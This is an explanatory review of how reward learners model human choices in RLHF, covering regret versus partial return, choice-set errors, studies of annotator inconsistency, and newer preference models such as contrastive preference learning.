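A perfect planner may behave identically under different rewards. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car merging into traffic, where the driver has one of four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward function gave speed enough weight. The learner initially gave each reward function a probability of 25%. The probability of the true one typically rose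 to about 50% after the learner watched the driver who planned three steps ahead, but stayed at about 25% after it watched the driver who planned seven ahead.

Random mistakes can be informative too, since their frequency reflects how much better one option is than another. But all these benefits depend on knowing the bias. When the learner treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than its initial guess, before it used any behaviour. On one grid, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumes the person weighed both rewards, so it infers that the nearby one is not much smaller than the distant one.

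These failures look severe partly because of how Chan and colleagues measured them. Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigns to the true reward function. A learner with a wrong model can assign nearly all its probability to a wrong reward function as it observes more behaviour, and the score penalises this heavily even if the wrong reward function would lead to similar actions.

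A rough model of the person's bias often prevented most of the damage. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that knew the person was short-sighted but confused heavy discounting with ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that learning more from a biased person than from a perfect planner still requires a precise model.

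### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A learner that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

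The choice set is the set of options the person considered. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person crossing a grid with lava, who picked the best route in one choice set while the learner assumed a different set. They then measured how much true return the trained system lost because of this mismatch.

The mismatch does no harm on average when both sets contain the best route and one set contains all of the other. The average loss was 0.04 when the learner's set was too small and −0.04, a slight gain, when it was too large. These figures are opposites because the person picks the same route from either set, so exchanging the sets only exchanges the right inference for the wrong one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse, though an individual error can still do harm. The learner tended to be overconfident when its set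 was too small and underconfident when it was too large.

In the severe case, the person overlooked the best route but considered some routes that are missing from the learner's set. The average loss over 24 trials was 2.06. In one example, the person had only two bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. That route was the longest in the learner's set and crossed the most lava, so the learner inferred that the person wanted long routes through lava, when the person wanted the opposite. Such failures were rare but very large. The median loss was zero, and a single loss of 24.7 accounts for half of the average.

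Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing these sets at random is unrealistic, so they also tried a more natural mistake. Their simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that a route had to end there, and never considered a better route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The learner wrongly treated that one route as considered and rejected, which resulted in a loss of 0.67.

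One suggestion is that designers who are unsure should assume a large choice set, which makes the severe case less likely. But this assumption can also lead to losses. The average loss was 0.23 when the learner's set contained everything the person had considered plus a better route.

Pairwise comparisons have the same problem under the regret model, even though the choice set is just the two segments on the screen. Regret measures each segment against the best decisions available, so someone who overlooks the tunnel in the earlier example will misjudge the regret of both segments despite having watched them.

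### Delivery tasks without a mismatch

Knox and colleagues simulated comparisons between segments of movement in 100 random versions of a delivery task. A vehicle crosses a grid that contains a destination and may contain hazards and squares with small bonuses or penalties. Each segment was three random moves from a random start.

In their main experiment, the learner assumed the same preference model that had generated the choices, so there was no mismatch. The results show how informative each model's choices are, but not the effect of assuming the wrong model. The table gives the number of tasks in which each model led to near-optimal behaviour, meaning a score above 0.9 on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour.

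| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Segments that end early help determine the constant that other comparisons leave undetermined, and partial return did even worse without them. Its disadvantage disappeared when segments had 20 steps and the choices had no noise.

In a separate test, some squares were gambles that ended the task with either a high or a low reward, with equal probability, while a safe square gave a reward of 50. The learner that used regret found near-optimal behaviour in all ten tasks in every condition. The learner that used partial return failed in all ten when the gamble's rewards were 1,000 or −50, although gambling was far better than playing safe. When the rewards were 100 or −1,000, it failed in all ten with noiseless choices and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. These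 results agree with the proof that noiseless choices by partial return can't be used to tell whether a gamble is worthwhile.

### Regret-based choices read as partial return

Knox and colleagues tested the mismatch by giving each learner choices generated by the other learner's model. Each learner did best with choices from its own model. Assuming partial return when choices were based on regret did less harm than the reverse. They conclude that learning with the regret model may be more sensitive to choices that depart from it. This does not worry them because they doubt that people choose by partial return, though a simulation cannot settle whether they are right.

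The two models have different restrictions, which may explain the asymmetry. A partial return learner with a flexible enough reward function can reproduce regret-based choices exactly, by treating each action's advantage as its reward. A regret learner can't always reproduce choices based on partial return, because the best action in every state must have an advantage of zero. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* constructs a task in which a learner assumes that choices are based on advantages when they are based on partial return, and learns a misaligned reward.

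*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the less harmful mismatch more closely. In 30 random delivery tasks, the learner was given choices based on regret but assumed they were based on partial return. It could assign a separate reward to each action in each square. When the data included steps in the absorbing state, a system that planned ahead with the mistaken reward performed about as well as one that greedily took the action with the highest learned value. Without those steps, the planning system did poorly, while the greedy one performed about the same as before. The 75 runs mentioned earlier, in which the two systems' returns differed, were among 1,080 runs on very small grids.

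In another of the paper's experiments, systems trained by trial and error in 100 tasks learned faster from the mistaken reward than from the true one, which confirms that the mistaken reward acts as a shaped reward in practice. But each mistaken reward was learned from 100,000 noiseless comparisons, far more than Christiano and colleagues collected from people for any one task. The simulated person's choices were also based on the exact regret of every segment, which real people may misjudge.

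### Errors planted in comparisons

More recent simulations have added errors that resemble carelessness or prejudice. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) compares two simulated annotators. One follows the Bradley–Terry model and errs mainly on close pairs. The other always picks the better segment, but the experimenters then reverse 10% or 15% of its answers at random. No reward function can explain the second pattern under Bradley–Terry, because the pattern breaks the model's rule that odds multiply.

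Random reversals shrink the inferred reward differences, but the better option still wins most of its comparisons. Errors that depend on the content of the segments can reverse the majority for a whole class of pairs. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) introduced such errors in simulated robot tasks. They reversed 10% to 40% of the answers, choosing, for example, pairs of similar segments, pairs in which the robot's joints exerted very different forces, or pairs that the current reward model scored almost equally.

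Li and colleagues tested these errors on RIME, a method designed to detect and filter out wrong answers. Content-dependent errors seriously degraded RIME's performance in some settings, and methods without such a filter outperformed it in most. Li and colleagues argue that filters built for random errors struggle with content-dependent ones because these follow a consistent pattern. In the walking task, however, RIME coped better with errors linked to joint forces than with random ones.

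*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) introduced five distortions at once, including extra weight on a segment's final steps, skipped pairs, ties and random reversals. The learned rewards differed substantially from those learned without the distortions, but the combined test can't show which distortion affected them most.

*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates an annotator who judges options by the true reward plus a bias of adjustable strength, so the bias is in the reward rather than the choice rule. A Bradley–Terry learner could fit this annotator's answers well and still recover the biased reward, so designers could not detect the bias from the fit.

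Whether a bias matters also depends on the form of the feedback. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) planted biases in numerical ratings and found that its system tolerated some random noise but struggled with systematic distortions. One bias shifted an annotator's ratings up or down by as much as 2 points. If the shift is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect comparisons, because the annotator still ranks the answers in the same order.

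A simulation also needs a realistic error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that Bradley–Terry reward learning degrades when more than 10% of answers are wrong, and that human annotators disagree about 25% of the time. The disagreement rate overstates the error rate, because two annotators who each err independently on 15% of pairs will disagree on about 25% of them, and some disagreements reflect different preferences instead of mistakes. A simulation that reverses 25% of the answers to match human disagreement therefore introduces too many errors.

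## Measurements of how people actually choose

Finding out which preference model people follow requires data from people rather than simulations, and the experimenter must know the reward function those people are using. Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a reward function and asked them to judge by it. In studies of language-model annotation, the annotators' reward function is unknown, which makes the results harder to interpret.

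### A delivery task with a taught reward

Knox and colleagues recruited the volunteers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had them judge the driving of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Each move had a reward of −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Entering a square with a coin added 1, and entering one with a roadblock subtracted 1. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either one ended the task. From every square, the best plan was to drive to the destination.

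The volunteers saw these amounts in dollars and were told to aim for the best financial result. They drove the van on practice maps, each teaching one or two rules, and then twice on the map used for the comparisons. Each volunteer then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, typically three moves long. They could prefer either segment, call the two the same, or say that they couldn't tell, in which case the researchers discarded the answer. Bad driving was obvious on this map but the best route was hard to work out, so the map did not favour the regret model, which assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour.

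The researchers kept 50 of the 143 volunteers. They removed 58 who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules, and another 35 who had ever preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs. The experiment depends on volunteers having learned the taught reward, and the filters make this more likely. They also removed many plain errors, since hitting a sheep is very bad under both partial return and regret. The results therefore describe only the roughly one-third of volunteers who understood the task and paid attention.

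The researchers also deliberately included many pairs on which partial return and regret favour different segments, rather than sampling at random from the nearly 30 million possible pairs of three-move segments. The two models might agree more often on randomly drawn pairs, which would reduce the difference in their accuracy.

### How well each model predicted the choices

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues gave each one the true reward function, fitted only its scale, and measured the cross-entropy loss on held-out preferences. They also tested a more flexible model, which gives separate weights to a segment's partial return, the value of its start and the value of its end. It includes the other two as special cases.

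| Model | Average loss | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 for every pair | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 69% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 74% |
| Flexible model | 0.548 | 76% |

The last column converts the losses to a more familiar scale. The regret model has the same loss as a forecaster who is 74% confident about every pair and right 74% of the time.

Regret describes these people better than partial return does, but the difference is modest, and most of the loss remains under every model. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict random slips, and when a person calls two segments the same, the penalty is at least 0.69 whatever the model predicts. The dataset averages fewer than 1.5 answers per pair, too few to show how much of the remaining loss a perfect model would remove. The flexible model, a partial yardstick, improved on chance by 0.145, compared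 with 0.120 for regret and 0.073 for partial return. Regret therefore gave about five-sixths of the improvement that these three quantities allow, and partial return about half.

The flexible model's weights show where the regret model goes wrong. With the weight on partial return scaled to 1, the weight on the end value was 0.94 and the weight on the start value was −0.53. The regret model requires 1 and −1, and the partial return model requires 0 for both. These people almost fully accounted for where the van ended up, but only about half corrected for where it started. Suppose two vans each make three perfect moves along an ordinary road, one starting 4 moves from the destination and the other 10. Both segments have zero regret and the same partial return, so both models predict a 50:50 split. The fitted weights predict that people choose the van closer to the destination about 70% of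 the time.

Adding a constant share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models' predictions, perhaps because the filters had already removed the careless volunteers whose answers it would explain.

Knox and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the logistic formula. They looked at pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return, so anyone who judged only by partial return would choose the first segment equally often in every pair. People's choices still varied with how much each segment changed the value of the van's position, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Partial return alone therefore can't explain these choices, whatever the shape of the noise.

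The experiment shows that people considered more than the rewards in a segment. Because the task involved no chance, the results can't show whether people judged segments by regret or by the change in expected return.

Because the researchers knew the reward, they could attribute the poor fit of partial return to the preference model rather than to differing values. This assumes that the volunteers adopted the reward they were taught. A volunteer who also found it rewarding to see a van make progress could choose by partial return and still appear to choose by regret.

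### What the models learned from the same choices

Knox and colleagues then hid the reward function and used each model to learn it from the volunteers' choices. The learner had to find six weights for features of the map, such as coins and sheep. It couldn't give every move its own reward, so a partial return learner could not reproduce the optimal advantage of every move, which it had done in the harmless mismatch described earlier.

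The researchers divided the 1,812 preferences into equal parts and learned a separate reward from each. With about 18 to 91 preferences per part, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, though the difference was not statistically significant for the smallest parts. With about 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model still had a slightly higher average return in all but three of these larger parts. From these results alone, assuming partial return mainly meant that the learner needed more data.

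But partial return did well only because of data the researchers had collected specifically to help it. They gathered the preferences in two rounds. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is the best possible, the reward learned from the 1,437 preferences in the first round scored 0.999 with the regret model and −12.7 with partial return.

The undetermined constant described earlier caused this, because in the first round both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the task ended. The second round added pairs in which only one segment ended the task, and pairs in which the segments ended it at different times. When the researchers removed only the pairs with segments that ended early, the partial return model's score fell back to −12.7.

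That score is weak evidence of how people choose, because a partial return learner could fail in the same way even if every volunteer judged exactly by partial return. The prediction losses are better evidence because they come from models that were given the true reward.

The flexible model predicted the choices best, but the rewards learned with it never led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with regret. Knox and colleagues also tried the learned rewards on 100 new maps with the same reward function. At two of the dataset sizes, those learned with partial return failed about twice as often as those learned with regret, but the overall difference between the models was not statistically significant at any size.

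### When nobody knows the true reward

Annotators who judge language-model answers have their own, unknown views of what is good. The RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes preferences as what developers use when a task has no right answer, such as judging which of two poems is better. Without a right answer, an odd choice could reflect an unusual value, a different rule for choosing or a mistake.

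Suppose annotators choose the longer of two answers 73% of the time. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Type | What the reward should be |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone values the longer answer by 1 more and follows Bradley–Terry | No modelling gap | Longer is better by 1 |
| Everyone values the answers equally, but length draws attention and adds 1 to the log-odds | Wrong preference model | Equal |
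| 73% of people firmly want the longer answer and 27% the shorter | Differing values | Depends on the person |
| Everyone strongly prefers the longer answer, but 54% of choices are random | Plain error | Longer is much better |

More data can rule out some of these. Asking the same people again would reveal firm disagreement, and random answers would keep the choice rate for every pair below 73%, however large the difference in quality. But further comparisons of the same kind cannot separate the first two explanations. If $r$ is the reward for an answer and $e$ is the pull of features that the person does not value, then

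$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} = \big[r(a) + e(a)\big] - \big[r(b) + e(b)\big]$$

The choices determine only the sum $r + e$, up to a constant, so a learner fits the data equally well whether it attributes everything to $r$ or to $e$. Separating the two requires other evidence, such as a taught reward or an experiment that changes the features without changing what people value.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, show how this problem arises with real data. They trained ten language models to predict the choices in HH-RLHF. Given only the text, all ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when the researchers added four features: an answer's length, whether it refused the request, how toxic it was, and how similar it was to the prompt.

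These features clearly help predict choices, though each had only a weak effect by itself. The improvement in prediction does not show why they help. Longer answers may contain more of what people want, or they may only look more thorough. Annotators may also never have noticed the length and instead responded to something that tends to accompany it. The study therefore shows that choices correlate with these features, which is compatible with either a wrong preference model or a correct one.

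### Annotators who contradict themselves

Inconsistent answers seem to be clearer evidence of error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for them in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a prompt was. The researchers found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 in PluriHarms.

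In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt. One annotator gave an ordinary greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by their likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person had no opinion but had to give a score | 25 |
| The person formed an opinion on the spot, influenced by whatever was salient | 14 |
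| The person misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 |
| The person had a real but unsettled opinion | 1 |

The instability is real, but its causes are less certain. The researchers distinguished the first two causes mainly by content. If someone's scores for a greeting varied, the researchers inferred that the person had no opinion. If the scores varied for an answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, they inferred that the person was weighing different considerations each time. So their finding that every inconsistency on generic content came from a lack of opinion follows largely from how they defined the categories.

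A person may also score answers generously one day and strictly the next, yet still prefer the same answer whenever two appear side by side. The 20% and 36% figures are therefore not estimates of how often pairwise choices would change.

PluriHarms also tested whether wording affects judgement. The researchers identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent and four in which one prompt was clearly more harmful. For the equivalent pairs, 17% of people's scores differed by more than 30 points. For the others, 8% of people rated the less harmful prompt higher by more than 15 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron while suppressing automatic shutdown.

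Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a response to surface wording. It could instead reflect a mistaken belief. The second request sounds more like ordinary engineering, so the person may not have known it was dangerous.

The more consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency rather than being random noise. Part of this pattern could be an effect of the scale, however, because someone who rates almost every prompt near 100 has less room to be inconsistent than someone who uses the middle of the scale. In that case, filtering meant to remove error would also remove people with more moderate views and change whose values the system learns. Ghafouri and colleagues say it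 is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

Consistent choices do not prove that the assumed preference model is correct. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the designers meant something else. An annotator who always judges by regret will also pass, even if the learner assumes partial return.

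Cyclic choices are another form of inconsistency, but they are hard to measure. Detecting a cycle among three answers to the same prompt requires comparisons of all three pairs, whereas HH-RLHF records one chosen and one rejected answer for each prompt. A single cycle is also weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because noise alone can produce one. If a person follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with A's reward 1 above B's and B's 1 above C's, and compares each pair once, the three choices form a cycle about 13% of the time. If the person chooses at random, they form a cycle 25% of the time. Showing that the preferences themselves are cyclic would require repeating each comparison enough times to establish which answer usually wins.

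### Annotators who go against stated principles

Researchers can compare annotators' choices with a written standard instead of comparing annotators with themselves. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) did this with 21 principles for chatbots, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty. For each pair of answers, they used the language model GPT-4o to determine which answer, if either, each principle favoured. They counted the principles as agreeing if at least one favoured an answer and none favoured the other.

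Where the principles agreed on which answer was better, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of pairs from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset about safety, the figure was 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

Annotators could have gone against the consensus of the principles for reasons other than carelessness. The consensus can rest on a single principle when the other 20 favor neither answer, and an annotator may reasonably care about something that is not on the list. The annotators had not been told to follow these principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged the answers, a limitation that Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When models chose between the HH-RLHF answers, GPT-4o went against the consensus of its own verdicts in under 1% of the pairs, but Claude 3.5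 Sonnet went against that consensus in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Since two capable models also departed from it fairly often, the human figures probably overstate the rate of plain error.

The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues used a logistic formula like Bradley–Terry, with the principles as competitors, to find which ones tended to win. In HH-RLHF, annotators most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low, as one might expect in data about avoiding harm.

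Buyl and colleagues found that no principle won all its conflicts. Because they treat everyone who labelled a dataset as a single annotator, their study can't distinguish between annotators who weigh the principles case by case and annotators who each follow a strict but different order of priorities.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to expect annotators' choices to vary. It describes each comparison as an act of interpretation, in which the annotator works out what the user is asking, which principles apply, and which should prevail. Two people with identical values could disagree at any of these steps, and a reward model would learn only from their final choices.

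Whether a deviation counts as an error also depends on the annotator's role. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority. A choice that the designers would reject is a mistake if annotators are standing in for them, but a legitimate decision if annotators have the authority to decide how a system should behave. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the suitable role for each.

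### Annotation as a survey

Survey researchers have long dealt with similar problems. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that RLHF is partly survey research, because it collects and combines human judgements, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a system may say. They find that current practice falls short of survey standards in four areas: construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure), defining the population that the raters represent, combining their answers, and interpreting the results.

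Their analysis focuses on how developers select and instruct raters. Developers tell raters in advance what good behaviour means, then filter out disagreements or merge them into one label. A choice made under such instructions may reveal the developer's values more than the rater's. For example, a rater who likes blunt answers may be told to choose polite ones. A learner that treats those choices as expressing the rater's own reward function will attribute the wrong values to the rater, though it may still learn exactly what the developer intended.

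The way annotators are selected also affects how often they agree. Buyl and colleagues note that Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF use their own ideas of helpfulness and harmlessness, while OpenAI chose annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers. Annotators chosen for agreeing with researchers will probably agree with one another more often, but that does not show that the wider public shares their preferences or that the preference model is correct.

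D'Alonzo and colleagues base their argument on a critical reading of OpenAI's public documents since 2017, not on measurements of raters' choices. They identify ways in which the data could misrepresent people's values, but do not estimate how much it does. Such an estimate would require the instructions, the rules for selecting raters and the answers that developers discarded. They find that developers currently disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well deployed systems reflect a range of views.

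### People who know they are training a system

Annotators may also adjust their choices because they know what the choices are for. Experiments on this have used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool used the game to study whether people behave differently when they are training an AI, and whether they do so even when they don't benefit from the training.

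*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reported five more experiments by the same researchers. According to WashU, their university, each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for payouts of $1 to $6. Participants who were told that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game held out for a fair share more often, even when it cost them money.

The researchers changed what people knew while keeping the game the same, which gives stronger evidence than comparing existing annotations. The change in behaviour is unlikely to come from differences in values between groups or from ordinary carelessness. It suggests that people who are training a system also consider what their choices will teach it. A learning algorithm that accounts only for the money on offer will misinterpret those choices.

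The harm from that misreading depends on what the learner is supposed to find out. The training answers will mislead a learner that needs to predict which offers people accept in everyday life, but they may be better evidence than ordinary behaviour for one that needs to learn how people want an AI to respond. A wish to teach the AI does not fully explain the participants' choices, because they continued to insist on fair offers after the researchers told them that their decisions no longer trained anything. This suggests that they had formed a habit.

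A later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), tested whether people deliberate about what they teach. In three experiments, some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. For some of them, these would include their own proposals. These participants rejected unfair offers, even though accepting would have earned them more immediately and could have taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when training AI, and that they often embed their biases in it.

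The choices alone do not show that rejecting low offers is a bias. The experimenters controlled the payments, but not how much the participants cared about fairness. Someone who values fair treatment more than a dollar or two can reject a low offer after careful thought without making a mistake.

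## Tests of more accurate models of the chooser

If people don't choose as the learner assumes, designers can give the learner a better preference model instead of trying to change the choices. Researchers have built such models for most of the failures described so far. Each is more realistic than the partial return model in some respect, but needs more computation, more data or more knowledge about the people choosing.

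### Approximating regret

Regret predicted the delivery volunteers' choices better than partial return did, but learning with it takes a lot of computation. Regret depends on the optimal values $V^*$ and $Q^*$, which change with the reward function, so an algorithm that updates its reward estimate thousands of times would have to solve the whole task again after each update.

Knox and colleagues avoid this with successor features. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of moves and the number of bonus squares crossed. For each policy in a library, the learner computes once how much of each feature the policy collects on average from each state. The policy's value under any new weights is then a weighted sum of these averages. The learner uses the value of the best policy in the library as its estimate of $V^*$.

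Suppose the library contains two routes to a goal worth 10, and each move earns −1. One route takes five moves, while the other takes nine and crosses three bonus squares. If the learner estimates that each bonus is worth 1, the routes are worth 5 and 4, so it takes 5 as the best achievable value. If the bonus estimate rises to 2, the routes are worth 5 and 7, and the learner's best value becomes 7 without any new planning. But if a route outside the library reaches the goal in six moves and crosses two bonus squares, the best achievable value with bonuses still valued at 2 is 8, so the learner underestimates it and misjudges regret.

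Knox and colleagues filled the library by generating random reward functions and finding the best policy for each. Their regret learner used this approximation on the delivery tasks, and its results show that the approximation works well enough on small maps with a few known features. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) call such algorithms brittle and doubt that they suit anything more complex than simple grids.

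### Learning a policy without a reward function

Contrastive preference learning keeps the regret model but removes the expensive step. It relies on a variant of reinforcement learning that gives a policy a bonus for randomness, with the size of the bonus set by a number $\alpha$. The best policy then gives every action some chance, and an action's advantage is proportional to the logarithm of its probability:

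$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

A segment's score is therefore $\alpha$ times the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. The learner can adjust the policy directly, without learning a reward function, until the policy's probabilities fit people's choices.

In the two-moves example, suppose that each square offers only two moves and $\alpha$ is 1. If a policy moves towards the goal 88% of the time and away 12%, the log-probabilities differ by 2 per move, or 4 per segment, which reproduces the observed 98% preference. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the learner cannot add a constant to every action's score, which removes the ambiguity that can make a partial return learner avoid ending a task. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited choices based on regret, the method recovers the best policy.

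"Contrastive Preference Learning" reports tests of its method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The segments were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time. A simulated person chose between segments by regret, estimated using an expert policy. The main baseline learned a reward under the partial return model and then trained a policy on it. When both methods received readings of the robot's state and few comparisons per segment, the contrastive method did better on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, the two performed about equally on most tasks. The contrastive method had 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train from images, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for the baseline.

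These experiments show that learning with regret can take little compute, but they don't show that it interprets people's choices better. The choices were simulated to follow regret, as the contrastive method assumed. The rival method also made the less harmful mistake of treating advantages as rewards, which Hejna and colleagues expected to help it.

The method has other drawbacks. With limited data, many policies fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the dataset. Hejna and colleagues therefore added a term that favours actions in the dataset. The method also requires knowing how heavily people discount the future.

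*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on contrastive preference learning for the same two reasons, doubts about partial return and the difficulty of training on a learned reward. Hejna and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, which developers already use for language models, is a special case of contrastive preference learning in which people compare single answers to the same prompt. Comparing whole conversations would make fuller use of the regret model, but in 2026 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still knew of no wide use of multi-turn comparisons in training.

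### Memorable moments and the order of events

Regret changes what people are supposed to add up over a segment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, question the addition itself. People may give more weight to a striking moment than to the rest of a clip, and the value of a step may depend on what came before it. In a double backflip, for example, a second rotation counts only if there has been a first, but a reward based on the robot's current position and action can't count rotations. Their model scores a segment as

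$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

where the reward $\hat r_t$ depends on everything up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, learns both quantities from people's choices. The system then trains on the rewards alone, so the weights serve as a model of how people judge, not of what they want.

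The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset themselves, then trained systems on the rewards that different models learned. The table gives average scores for three groups of simulated tasks, with higher scores better:

| Learned from | Maze navigation | Walking and hopping | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| History-dependent rewards, equal weights | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
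| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| No learning: true task reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

The gain was large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. With 300 comparisons, the method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips, which a reward without memory failed to teach.

However, the Preference Transformer differs from its rivals in its type of network as well as its preference model. It also performed well when the choices came from a program that always picked the higher partial return, even though the ordinary model describes those choices correctly. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of history produces a reward that is easier to train on, which may also explain some of its advantage with human choices. But on some easy tasks, the ordinary learners did worse with human choices than with the program's, which suggests that the people were not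 simply choosing by partial return.

Different combinations of weights and rewards can also produce the same score. For example, two steps with rewards of 4 and 0 and weights of 0.5 each give a score of 2, and so do rewards of 2.5 and 0 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. More comparisons rule out some combinations, but the training loss does not ensure that the weights capture only attention and the rewards only what people value.

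Hejna and colleagues used human choices from this project to compare the three approaches on walking and hopping. They had only 100 or 500 comparisons per dataset, so they first trained a model to predict the person's choices and used it to label many more pairs for contrastive learning. On this scale, 100 is roughly expert performance:

| Behaviour in the dataset | Partial return | Preference Transformer | Contrastive learning |
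|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, partly expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking, recorded during training | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopping, partly expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopping, recorded during training | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Neither of the newer models is consistently better. Hejna and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning did badly on the second dataset because one person had labelled it using pre-planned rules that may not have matched regret. If so, the result illustrates the modelling gap, since a preference model that suits most people can fail with a particular annotator.

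### Separating goals from expectations

The regret model assumes that people know how a task works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows how this assumption can mislead a learner, using an example in which a robot on a grid should reach a treasure near the right-hand edge. The person comparing segments of the robot's behavior wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer segments that head left. A learner that assumes the person chooses by regret and has accurate beliefs will infer a large reward at the left edge.

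Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return avoids this by giving the learner two functions to fit:

$$\text{score}(\sigma) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{\text{end}})$$

Here $V$ is whatever future reward the person expects, whether or not they are right. The learner can attribute the attraction of the left edge to $V$ and train the system on $r$ alone. The learner can separate $r$ from $V$ because $V$ depends only on where a segment ends. If two segments end in the same square, their expected future rewards cancel, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards along the way.

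The paper's main theorem has two assumptions. First, some reward function describes the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. Second, the person judges a segment by imagining how it would continue, using one fixed picture of how the world works and how the system will act. The imagined continuation need not be accurate, but in that picture the starting point must not affect what happens in the very long run. Under these assumptions, some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces the person's preferences between segments, and the $r$ in any such pair ranks complete futures as the person does.

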